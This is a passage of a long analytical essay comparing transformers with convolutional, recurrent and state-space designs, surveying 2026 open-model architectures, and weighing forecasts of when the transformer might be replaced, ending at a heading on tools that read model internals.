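The transformer is now the incumbent design for language models, but it began as a challenger. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it soon replaced recurrent networks in language. From 2020 it also displaced convolutional networks in image recognition. Both older designs have since improved, and recurrent layers have returned inside some of the best open language models. These contests are easier to study than those between ships or lithography machines, because researchers can retrain an old network with new methods and see how much of the performance gap came from its design.

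### How the designs work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares its query with the keys of the tokens before it. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the values:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

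If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. "Full attention" means every token can draw on every earlier one.

A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons in each head, and a text of 2,000 requires about 2 million, so doubling the length quadruples the work. When the model generates text, it compares only its newest token with the earlier ones, but it has to keep all their keys and values in memory. This cache doubles in size when the text doubles in length.

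Convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and applies the same weights everywhere. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. Each layer combines nearby pixels, so distant parts of the picture affect each other only after several layers. *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) treats this local bias as a handicap for long-range relationships, though it suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong together. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and processes them much like tokens, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

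A recurrent network reads tokens in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, called its state. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But older recurrent networks had to finish one token before starting the next, which made training slow on chips that do many calculations at once. The state also loses some information about the text because its size is fixed.

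Linear attention connects the two designs. It replaces the exponential in the formula with a product of two parts, one depending on the query and the other on the key. The network can then add up the keys and values once and reuse the running total for every later query. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that this is a recurrent network, with a state of d² + d numbers for a head whose vectors have length d. If d is 128, the state holds 16,512 numbers, while full attention stores 256 per token. Full attention therefore needs more memory after 65 tokens and about 15,500 times as much after a million. The linear layer saves that memory but cannot look up an individual token.

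Simple linear attention only adds to its state, so old and new information pile up. A newer version, Gated DeltaNet, lets old contents fade, looks up the value the state already returns for a key, and adds some or all of the difference between that value and the new one. Suppose the state returns 5 and the new value is 8. Simple addition would give 13, while Gated DeltaNet gives 8 if it adds the whole difference and 6.5 if it adds half.

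State-space models reach a similar result from the equations that engineers use for systems that change over time:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

When A, B and C are fixed, a computer can process the whole text as one long convolution, which makes training fast. The best-known version, Mamba, lets the input control what the network writes, reads and forgets (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). This makes Mamba more selective, but it can no longer use the convolution and needs a special algorithm instead.

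### Convolutional networks after 2020

Researchers mostly compared image networks on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, was the usual point of comparison. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept its design and changed only the training. They blended training images together, distorted them randomly, used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and trained for much longer.

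Accuracy reached 80.4 per cent, compared with 75.3 for the original recipe and 76.1 for a widely used later version. A shorter recipe, with about as many passes through the data as the original, reached 78.1 per cent, so newer methods helped even without longer training. The rest of the gain came with six times as many passes and larger training images. But the best earlier recipe in the comparison had already reached 79.5 per cent, which means much of the improvement predated the new recipe.

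They wanted a fair baseline for judging new designs and weren't trying to save an old one. They also warned that using the same training recipe for two networks doesn't guarantee a fair test, since the recipe may suit one design better.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, responded more directly to the transformer. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin, a vision transformer that applies attention within small windows, but never added attention. They named the result ConvNeXt.

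| Stage of the redesign | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with an older training recipe | 76.1 |
| Training recipe close to Swin's | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed, and image cut into patches | 79.5 |
| Separate filter for each channel, and a wider network | 80.5 |
| Blocks rearranged, with filters enlarged from 3×3 to 7×7 | 80.6 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation steps, and a simpler kind of normalisation | 81.5 |
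| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0 |
| Swin-T, the transformer of similar size | 81.3 |

Training alone accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points, or nearly half. Anyone who compared Swin with the old ResNet-50 score would have credited the transformer's design with a gain that came from its training.

Every design change in the table came from vision transformers, which strongly suggests spillover. But Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied each one in convolutional networks during the previous decade, though not together. The transformer supplied few new parts and mainly contributed a combination that worked and a reason to try it on the older design.

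Defenders of the transformer could still argue that its advantage appears only at large scale. *Dive into Deep Learning* reports that vision transformers beat ResNets by a wide margin when both the models and the datasets are larger. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that such comparisons often used weak convolutional networks and gave them less computing power. They trained NFNets, a convolutional family published around the same time as the first vision transformers, on about 4 billion labelled images.

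The largest NFNet reached 90.3 per cent on ImageNet, or 90.4 per cent with an extra training technique, after about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Two vision transformers that scored 90.2 and 90.3 per cent would have needed an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours. A third needed 280,000 to reach 90.45 per cent. NFNets had been tuned for that chip and ran less well on others, so their ability to match the transformers depended partly on the hardware.

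Smith and colleagues did not change the NFNet design. Without extra data, the best reported score for an NFNet was 86.8 per cent, so the network had been further from its limit than its published results suggested. Taking those results for its limit would be the same mistake that Henderson found among lithography experts. A late jump in an old technology's performance can therefore come from a bigger budget, with no improvement to the technology.

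Convolutional networks matched vision transformers in accuracy but did not win back their old position. Smith and colleagues describe vision transformers as increasingly replacing them, and suggest that one practical reason is that developers can use similar transformer components for images and text.

### Recurrent models return

Recurrent language models received much less of this kind of effort at first. In vision, *ResNet strikes back* appeared about a year after the vision transformer. In language, Tan and colleagues trace the modern line of work on linear attention to 2020, three years after the transformer, and the first recurrent hybrid in their list of major models dates from January 2025.

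One likely reason is that convolutional networks already trained efficiently and needed only better recipes to compete, while recurrent networks needed new mathematics and software before anyone could train them at a comparable size. Neglect probably mattered too, since a laboratory with a working transformer had little reason to risk a large training budget on another design. The two explanations are hard to separate because neglect also leaves the mathematics and software undeveloped.

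The revival of recurrent designs borrowed heavily from the transformer. Linear attention began as a way to simplify attention, and Mamba-2 restructures a state-space model so that much of its calculation is multiplication of large blocks of numbers, which suits the chips used to train transformers. As the sailing ship effect would suggest, a displaced technology gained from its successor. But the people who did the work were mostly trying to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and few of them had any stake in the older recurrent networks.

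Recall remained the main weakness of recurrent models. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that two models can predict ordinary text about equally well but differ greatly in associative recall, such as finding the number that appeared beside a name much earlier in the text. Average scores barely reflect this difference because most words in most texts don't depend on exact recall. Developers of large models have therefore usually combined recurrent layers with some attention.

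### What the leading open models use

Many models now reduce the compute or memory that attention needs without using recurrence. Grouped-query attention is still full attention, but several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. Sliding-window attention limits each token to its recent neighbours. Sparse attention estimates which parts of the text matter and attends only to those. Other methods compress the stored keys and values.

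Tan and colleagues recorded the designs of 59 model releases from 14 families up to 22 September 2026, 58 of which came with enough detail to classify. They call a model a hybrid if it mixes two or more of these mechanisms, so a hybrid may contain no recurrence. The table's last two columns split their hybrids according to each release's description.

| Period | Releases | One kind of attention | Hybrid, attention only | Hybrid with recurrent layers |
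|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| January to September 2026 | 27 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Hybrids rose from 36 to 63 per cent of releases between the last two periods. Those with recurrent layers rose only from 24 to 33 per cent, so most of the growth came from mixing different kinds of attention. Six of the nine recurrent hybrids in 2026 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba and chose the releases by judgement, so these percentages may not represent the whole field.

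They also compared eleven high-performing open models from the same date. "Open" here means that anyone can download the trained weights.

| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Sparse attention in every layer | GLM-5.3 |
| Sliding windows in 60 layers, full attention in 10 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Sparse attention in 57 layers, full attention in 3 | MiniMax-M3 |
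| Compressed or sparse attention with sliding windows | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer | Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi K3 |
| About three recurrent layers for each sparse-attention layer | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash |

Five of the eleven models contain recurrent layers, and only one uses full attention throughout. All eleven can still retrieve individual tokens from earlier in the text. Some leading models now use recurrence in most of their layers, but none of them has dropped attention entirely.

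### Gains and reversals

The best-matched comparison comes from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The Qwen team trained three networks on the same 480 billion tokens of text, each with 25 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active for each token. One network used full attention throughout. The other two replaced three quarters of it, one with sliding windows and the other with Gated DeltaNet, which is recurrent. Across nine tests, full attention averaged 49.9, sliding windows 51.2 and Gated DeltaNet 53.8. The Gated DeltaNet network beat full attention on eight of the nine.

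This is a surprisingly good result for a change meant to save money. The experiment was small by current standards, though, because developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, but did not specifically measure recall from very long texts, where a fixed-size state should do worst.

Recurrent layers are still improving. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports experiments that replaced Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the state fade at different rates. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

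MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, had a worse experience. Its first large models in 2025 used seven layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention. For M2 it went back to full attention throughout. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the earlier hybrids had appeared to match full attention on standard tests, but that clear weaknesses emerged at larger scale in reasoning that needed several linked steps. MiniMax also tried sliding windows while developing M2:

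| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from English with material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Someone who looked only at the first three rows would have approved the design that uses less compute. These figures are evidence against sliding windows in particular. MiniMax describes the weaknesses of linear attention but gives no comparable table for it.

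The Qwen and MiniMax results conflict less than they seem to. MiniMax also found little difference on short tests, and its sliding-window networks continued from earlier training, whereas the Qwen team compared designs over a full training run. The important disagreement is over whether one full-attention layer in four is enough for long and difficult tasks. Qwen's developers presumably think it is, since they have built their later models on that assumption.

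MiniMax soon moved away from full attention, and by June 2026 its M3 model used sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A small "index" calculation scores earlier tokens and picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens each, and the main attention reads only those 2,048 tokens. In a model with 109 billion parameters, this performed about as well as full attention and cut the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4 with a context of a million tokens.

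Their cost formulas show where the saving comes from. If the index uses vectors as long as those in the main attention, the saving is:

saving = 2G / (1 + 8,192 × G / N)

N is the number of tokens, and G is the number of query heads that share one set of keys. With G at 16, the formula gives 28.4 at about a million tokens, which matches the published figure, but only 6.4 at 32,768 tokens. The result can never exceed 32 because the index still compares every token with every earlier one, so the method greatly reduces the quadratic computation but doesn't remove it.

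DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, has also kept the transformer while reducing the computation and memory its attention needs. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports further reductions. The computation for each new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need 0.9 gigabytes, compared with about 390 in DeepSeek's first model.

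These large improvements came in exactly the area where recurrent models threatened the transformer, but the reports say DeepSeek and MiniMax wanted to serve AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and accumulate huge amounts of text. On a chart, the improvements would look like a sailing ship effect, but the demand from agents would have existed without any recurrent rival. Work on more efficient attention also began before the recurrent revival. The papers that Tan and colleagues cite for shared keys and for sparse attention date from 2019 and 2020. An existing trend accelerated by demand explains most of this progress, although competition may have added to it.

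### Diffusion, world models and continual learning

Every model in the tables above writes one token after another, whereas a diffusion language model works on many positions at once. In the common version, developers train it by hiding some of the tokens in a text and having it predict them. To write, it starts with a passage of hidden tokens and repeatedly fills in the positions where its predictions are most confident, until none are hidden.

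A diffusion model does more arithmetic so that it can generate text in fewer steps. An ordinary model writes 100 tokens in 100 steps and processes one new token in each. A diffusion model might take 20 steps, but if it processes all 100 positions every time, it does 2,000 token calculations. It can still finish sooner, because chips often sit partly idle when they produce one token at a time. A diffusion model also can't reuse a cache as easily, since later changes to one part of the passage can affect the rest.

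Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, an experimental diffusion language model, in May 2025. Many diffusion language models contain a transformer that can use the text on both sides of a gap. Diffusion changes a model's training and text generation more than its architecture. Tan and colleagues deliberately covered only models that generate text token by token, so their inventory can't show how widely developers have adopted diffusion.

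Some proposals would change the paradigm as well. One is to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, often after a particular action. A robot could use a world model to compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. Developers can train one on video or on records of actions and their effects, and it may contain a transformer, a recurrent network or both. The important differences are the data it learns from and the planning it makes possible.

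Continual learning would let a system keep updating its weights while people use it. Current language models usually have fixed weights between releases, and new information is supplied in their context. *DeepSeek-V4* presents efficient long contexts as a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning". But long contexts could also delay the adoption of continual learning. If a model can reread a million tokens of notes with little compute, its developers have less reason to accept the difficulties of updating its weights every day, such as the loss of old skills.

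These approaches overlap more than their names suggest. Gated DeltaNet's correction is mathematically one step of gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, and it reduces the error in the value that the state returns for the latest key. This kind of recurrent layer therefore learns in a limited sense as it processes text, but the changes are stored in its temporary state and disappear when the text ends. A continual learning system would need a way to select which of those changes to keep.

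### Chips and software as supporting products

Adner and Kapoor's account of lithography applies fairly well to transformers and their challengers. The supporting products are the chips, the low-level programs that run calculations on them, and the software that serves a model to many users. The emergence challenge is whatever these products still lack to support a new design. The extension opportunity is how much the transformer can improve with the same kind of support.

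MiniMax encountered the emergence challenge. Its M2 report describes an "infrastructure gap" between linear designs and full attention, which had years of engineering behind it. Many linear designs were limited by how fast data could move through memory, lost quality when stored at low precision, and didn't work well with standard methods for reusing a prompt or drafting several tokens at once. MiniMax also found that reliable tests for subtle weaknesses were expensive. Such tests are a supporting product too, because nobody can safely approve a new design without them.

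Parts of this gap have since narrowed. The Qwen team's software for Gated DeltaNet runs two to three times faster than an earlier version when the network processes text, and about twice as fast in the backward part of training. Transformers also benefit from better software. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly to reuse existing software and hardware, and wrote new programs for the rest. Reading a million-token prompt became 14.2 times faster, although the arithmetic for attention fell by a factor of 28.4. The difference suggests that current chips and software capture only part of the possible saving.

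Recurrent hybrids resemble immersion lithography, which replaced the older machines in four years because chipmakers could keep their masks and resists. A hybrid runs on the same chips as a transformer, is trained on the same text and keeps some attention for recall. Only the recurrent layers need new software. Hybrids should therefore spread quickly if Adner and Kapoor are right, and they have done so among open models.

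Purely recurrent models have a harder task, because they would have to solve the recall problem while sparse attention keeps getting more efficient. Their emergence challenge is real, and the transformer's extension opportunity is large. In lithography, replacement was slowest, or never happened, when both were high. Diffusion models need different serving software and changes to reinforcement-learning methods built for token-by-token writing. World models and continual learning need new data and new tests, and a system that changes every day would also need repeated checks. The account suggests an order in which these designs might spread, but gives no dates.

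As in the lithography study, the incumbent's room for improvement is hard to separate from how long it has lasted. The compute formulas help a little. For example, they show in advance that MiniMax's method can't reduce compute by more than a factor of 32 without a more efficient index. Qwen's sparse attention already reduces indexing compute by scoring compressed blocks instead of individual tokens.

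As in lithography, how far the transformer has already been replaced depends on how it is defined. Most of Kimi K3's layers are recurrent. Of the eleven leading open models, only one is a transformer if the term requires full attention in every layer, but all eleven are if it requires only some form of attention.

### Where the comparison with shipyards fails

Laboratories can switch designs much more easily than shipyards could. A shipyard that moved from wood to iron needed different tools and workers, while a laboratory that changes designs can use the same chips, most of the same data and often the same staff. MiniMax went from mostly linear attention to full attention and then to sparse attention in about a year and a half.

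Researchers can even convert a finished model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) starts with full-attention Qwen3 models and replaces three quarters of their attention layers with linear ones. In the 8-billion-parameter version, 9 layers keep full attention and 27 change. The new layers inherit the old query, key, value and output weights, and only the added parts, such as the gates that control forgetting, start from scratch. Lai and colleagues likewise report converting trained full-attention models to sparse attention with almost no loss. The closest maritime equivalent is the *Great Britain*, whose owners refitted it several times as the balance between sail and steam changed, but refitting a ship didn't produce a design that others could copy for free.

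Conversion works because the old and new layers do similar jobs. It would help much less in switching to a system that learns continually from its own experience, because such a system requires different training and data as well as different layers.

Even small design changes can cause problems that appear late in training. When the Qwen team removed word-order information from the full-attention layers of a hybrid model, early training looked almost the same. After later training, the altered model was much more likely to write without stopping. A laboratory may therefore change its design in a week but need months to learn whether the change was a mistake.

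Ownership also differs. In Filatrella and De Liso's model, the incumbent technology improves because its maker would lose sales to a rival. Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax don't depend on attention in that way, because they can use a recurrent design if it works better, as Alibaba has already done. This removes much of the motive behind the sailing ship effect in the strict sense. It also makes spillover easier, because the same team may work on both designs and has no reason to keep them apart.

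Finally, the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini do not publish the details of their architectures, so the inventory by Tan and colleagues has no entry for them. These families include the strongest public models, so the evidence on open models may be a poor guide to what the most capable systems use. A closed laboratory could have adopted recurrent hybrids before the open ones did, or kept full attention because it could afford to. Prices and response times are only weak evidence of a model's design, since better chips, a smaller model or a subsidy can make any design look efficient.

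## Forecasts of when today's approach to AI will be replaced

A forecast of what will replace today's AI may be about a new architecture or a new paradigm, and the two may come at different times. It also matters whether either change comes before AI systems do most AI research, because progress after that may be very different from past progress.

### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule estimates how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. In its usual form, something of age t survives a further s years with probability:

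t / (t + s)

The transformer dates from June 2017, so in December 2026 it is about 9.5 years old. The rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 9.5 years. If t is its current age, the chance of replacement within s years is s / (t + s), which is about 10 per cent for the next year and one in four for the next 3.2 years. The middle 95 per cent of the distribution for its remaining life runs from three months to 370 years, so the rule excludes very little.

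The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same formula in 1993. He reasoned that if we come across something at a random moment in its life, we are as likely to be in the first half of that life as in the second. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts this but points out that it holds only while we don't know the thing's age. Once we do, the chance of surviving s more years is:

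Π(t + s) / Π(t)

Here Π(t) is the proportion of such things that last at least t years. The result equals t / (t + s) for every age only if Π(t) falls in proportion to 1/t. The things would then have no typical lifespan, since half of those that reach age 5 would reach 10, and half of those that reach 50 would reach 100.

Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves picked six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

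There have been too few leading AI designs to know whether they have a typical lifespan. Lithography shows how much a different assumption can change the forecast. By Adner and Kapoor's count, new generations of lithography equipment became dominant seven times in 37 years. If AI architectures changed at that average rate, with the same chance every year, the probability of a change within 3.2 years would be 45 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

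The rule is also ambiguous about whether age predicts the median or the average remaining life. In the formula above, the median remaining life equals the age, but the average is infinite because of the small chance of an enormously long life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a version in which the average remaining life is proportional to age. If the average equals the age, the survival probability becomes (t / (t + s))². The transformer's median remaining life then drops from 9.5 years to 3.9, and the time by which it has a one-in-four chance of being replaced drops from 3.2 years to 1.5.

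### Alexander's argument

In 2026 Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who think language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and who conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about.

Alexander argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs another breakthrough should allow a one-in-four chance that the breakthrough arrives within three to five years, depending on how big it must be. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he puts the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years and the 25th percentile at three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years and the 25th percentile is five.

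This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure a new paradigm is decades away. It is much weaker as an estimate of when the transformer will be replaced, because the result depends heavily on the starting date. The table applies the rule to five landmarks from Alexander's list.

| Landmark | Median further wait (years) | One-in-four chance within (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer neural networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 |
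| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Models that reason at length before answering, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 |

Someone who dates today's approach from the reasoning models of 2024 should expect the next big change in about two years, while someone who dates it from the start of neural networks should expect it in about sixty. Alexander also had to choose a start date in an earlier post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which asks how long the rapid growth in AI's abilities will last. He noted that people date this growth "sort of arbitrarily" from 2019, and used that date to calculate a 22 per cent chance that the trend would end within two years. He described the rule as being about averages, but the 22 per cent comes from the median version, and the version based on averages gives 40 per cent.

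Alexander's list also mixes additions with replacements. The advances of 2022 and 2024 changed how developers trained and used transformers but left the architecture in place. An advance "as exciting as" the transformer could also leave it in place, and alignment researchers would then keep more of their existing tools than his figures seem to suggest.

Alexander considers whether new ideas are getting harder to find. He argues that fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the gap between advances roughly constant. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast, he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait for a replacement.

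Suppose research effort has grown by 30 per cent a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate. If we apply the rule to total effort instead of years, the median wait would be the time it takes to do as much work again as has been done since 2017, which is only 2.5 years. There would be a one-in-four chance of a wait of about one year or less.

But this assumes that the extra researchers are looking for a replacement. Researchers who reduce the computation that attention requires are extending the transformer's life, as makers of better lenses did for optical lithography. Alexander himself expects laboratories not to risk new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If so, growth in the field could delay a replacement, and his estimate is not an upper bound.

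He also expects any change to be quick once it is needed. If scaling stopped working, he thinks laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would then resume at about the old rate. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. A quick change is plausible if the replacement is a new kind of layer that runs on the same chips and learns from the same text. X-ray lithography is a discouraging precedent for bigger changes, because it never became ready despite IBM's heavy spending.

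### The Frankle–Rush wager

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on the transformer's future. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art ...", and Rush bet against. The full proposition, given in Manifold's play-money prediction market on the wager, *Is attention all you need?*, covers "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

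Rush explained his side in October 2022 on the CS224U podcast. He had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a researcher on a small budget could still invent something radically new. He had also just prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that nothing important was different, at least in the core design.

Even so, Rush said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Laboratories have to plan very large models years ahead, so they become conservative. Chip designers build for the transformer because it works, which makes alternatives harder to try. He called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

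Frankle argues mainly from history. On the podcast Latent Space in May 2023, he pointed out that convolutional and recurrent networks had lasted for decades and were still in use. TubeGraph summarises a later interview in which he called the idea that something will suddenly eclipse the transformer "ahistorical", because the field advances in leaps separated by long periods of consolidation. This doesn't help much in predicting when the transformer will be replaced, since a leap can end a period of consolidation at any time. Recurrent networks stayed in use for decades, but the transformer overtook them in language within a few years.

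Frankle is very likely to win. All the leading open models in Tan and colleagues' September 2026 comparison use some form of attention, and less than a month remains. The main uncertainty is what counts as "Transformer-like". When Frankle predicted victory on Latent Space, a colleague replied that a lot depended on what counted as attention. Rush has ruled that a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. He was unsure about diffusion models.

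Hybrid models make the bet harder to judge. In Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, three out of four layers are recurrent, which is close to what Rush hoped for when he took the bet, and he could fairly count that in his favor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also don't publish the designs of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so outsiders can't check what kind of model holds the top position on many of the benchmarks.

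### What other forecasters expect

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a nearly identical question for the same date, written by its users will_aldred and elifland. The group's estimate was 72 per cent with 13 forecasters and has since risen to 98 per cent with 20. The Manifold market on the wager has been as low as 64 per cent.

In an older Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), 66 forecasters gave a 94 per cent chance that transformer-derived designs would still lead language modelling in December 2025. They appear to have been right, though this was easier because "transformer derived" covers almost any hybrid.

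Estimates change a great deal with the definition:

- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has stood at 16 per cent. A hybrid with transformer components does not count as a loss.
- A stricter Manifold question asks whether a genuinely different architecture will reach the frontier by the end of 2026. In the spring of 2026 one trader bought at 22 per cent and thought the right figure was 35, citing an Nvidia model that replaces 92 per cent of its attention layers with Mamba-2.
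- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has moved between 51 and 44 per cent. A hybrid qualifies only if attention does more than half the work of combining information from different tokens, measured by parameters.

The AGI question has the most careful definition, but it counts linear attention as attention while excluding recurrence, even though linear attention is a recurrent network. Gated DeltaNet could be classified either way, so two honest judges could resolve the question in opposite ways for the same Qwen model.

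These markets are small, some with only a handful of traders, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Forecasters mostly agree that attention will remain in use in some form for the next year or so. They are much less sure that the first AGI will rely mainly on it.

For alignment researchers, a more useful question would be whether a particular tool will still work on the leading models. Metaculus may count a hybrid model as a transformer if one in four of its layers uses attention, but a tool that has to track every exchange of information between tokens might still fail on it.

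### Those who expect a different paradigm

The strongest doubts about today's approach concern how systems learn, and a new kind of layer would not resolve them. Alexander reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects deep learning to be combined with something else. The kind of system LeCun expects could still use attention, so his view leaves open how much would change inside the network.

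Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues more specifically that a system trained to imitate people can't become a true continual learner. A language model can copy what an expert would write today. But a person who works on a new problem for a year comes to understand things that nobody had written down at the start, and imitating past writing doesn't give a model the process by which that person learned them.

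Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this under Alexander's post. One objected that developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as well as by imitation. Another replied that this doesn't answer Byrnes, who thinks a continual learner has to be trained as one from the start. Byrnes has said he believes later training can't turn a language model into a real continual learning algorithm, but he didn't argue for that in the article they were discussing.

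The disagreement is partly about whether the obstacle to continual learning is technical or commercial. One of the readers suspected it was commercial, because a company that let its own copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again with each better model, and developers release new ones every few months. If so, continual learning may arrive soon after progress in the base models slows, because laboratories would then have a reason to pay for it. If Byrnes is right, money alone won't be enough, and the timing depends on an idea that perhaps nobody has had yet.

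Continual learning could also exist for years before it replaced anything if systems learned too slowly. Another reader imagined a system that learned on the job but needed a hundred times as many examples as a person. Someone who now shows a colleague a task five or ten times would have to show the system 500 to 1,000 times.

Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, the best-known older recurrent networks. This is some evidence that the transformer is not the best possible design, but Altman gave no date for a successor.

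People can expect today's approach to last without thinking the transformer is ideal. Alexander thinks the best forecast of AI progress is to extrapolate from language models, even if they eventually fail, because a new paradigm would probably start where those models stopped. One trader in the Manifold market on the wager sold his bet against transformers because he had come to expect researchers to give up most of their search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

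### When AI systems do the research

Automated research could speed up both refining transformers and searching for their successor, though probably not equally. AI systems can write and test code quickly, but they can't shorten a training run that has to reach a certain size before its results are informative.

Suppose a faster program for sparse attention takes 20 working days to write and 2 to test. If AI does the writing ten times faster, the job falls from 22 days to 4. Suppose a new architecture also takes 20 days to write but needs 60 days of training and testing. The same help cuts that job only from 80 days to 62. Refinement becomes 5.5 times faster, while the search for a replacement becomes only 1.3 times faster.

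Laboratories' experience in 2026 suggests that the second kind of delay is real. MiniMax and the Qwen team both tried designs with weaknesses that early or standard tests had missed. An automated search that relied on short tests would have kept both designs. It would also tend to favour small improvements to transformers, which raise scores immediately, over a new design that needs a year of work before it can compete.

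But automation also helps challengers. Rush argued in part that everything around a model suits the transformer, and MiniMax's "infrastructure gap" was partly a lack of software. AI systems that program well could write much of the missing software, which would leave chips as the slower part to change. It also helps challengers that finished models can be converted to a new architecture with little compute.

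Refining today's approach to AI may also be enough to lead to its replacement. *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, an essay by a machine-learning student, compares cases from the history of technology. Engineers improved steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat, and Carnot then drew on those engines to found thermodynamics. Doctors, by contrast, had a smallpox vaccine for some 75 years before germ theory, but could make only limited use of vaccination until microbiology explained it. Automated work on transformers would bring the next paradigm closer if that paradigm emerges the way thermodynamics did, but most of the work would not help if it emerges the way germ theory did.

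So far, the open models released in 2026 look more like a refinement of today's approach than a replacement for it, since the leading ones in Tan and colleagues' inventory all still use some attention. That doesn't show what automated research will do, because we can't tell from the inventory which work was done by AI systems and which by their developers.

The Lindy rule can also give a rough estimate of whether the transformer will be replaced before AI systems begin to do most AI research. If they begin s years from now, and this date is unrelated to architecture, the chance that the transformer is replaced first is again s / (t + s).

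| AI does most AI research in | Transformer replaced first | Deep learning replaced first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 11% |
| 5 years | 34% | 24% |
| 10 years | 51% | 38% |

On a short timeline, today's architecture will probably still be in use when AI systems take over most of the research. Alignment methods for transformers would matter at that point, even if those systems soon designed a different architecture.

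The assumption that the two dates are unrelated is weak. If Byrnes is right that good research requires continual learning, AI systems can't do most of the research until a new paradigm arrives. If language models can do the research without continual learning, they may be doing most of it before then, and may find the new paradigm themselves. A language model that worked on one open-ended research problem for months, and kept getting better at it without new training, would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

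## Tools that read a model's internals or its written reasoning

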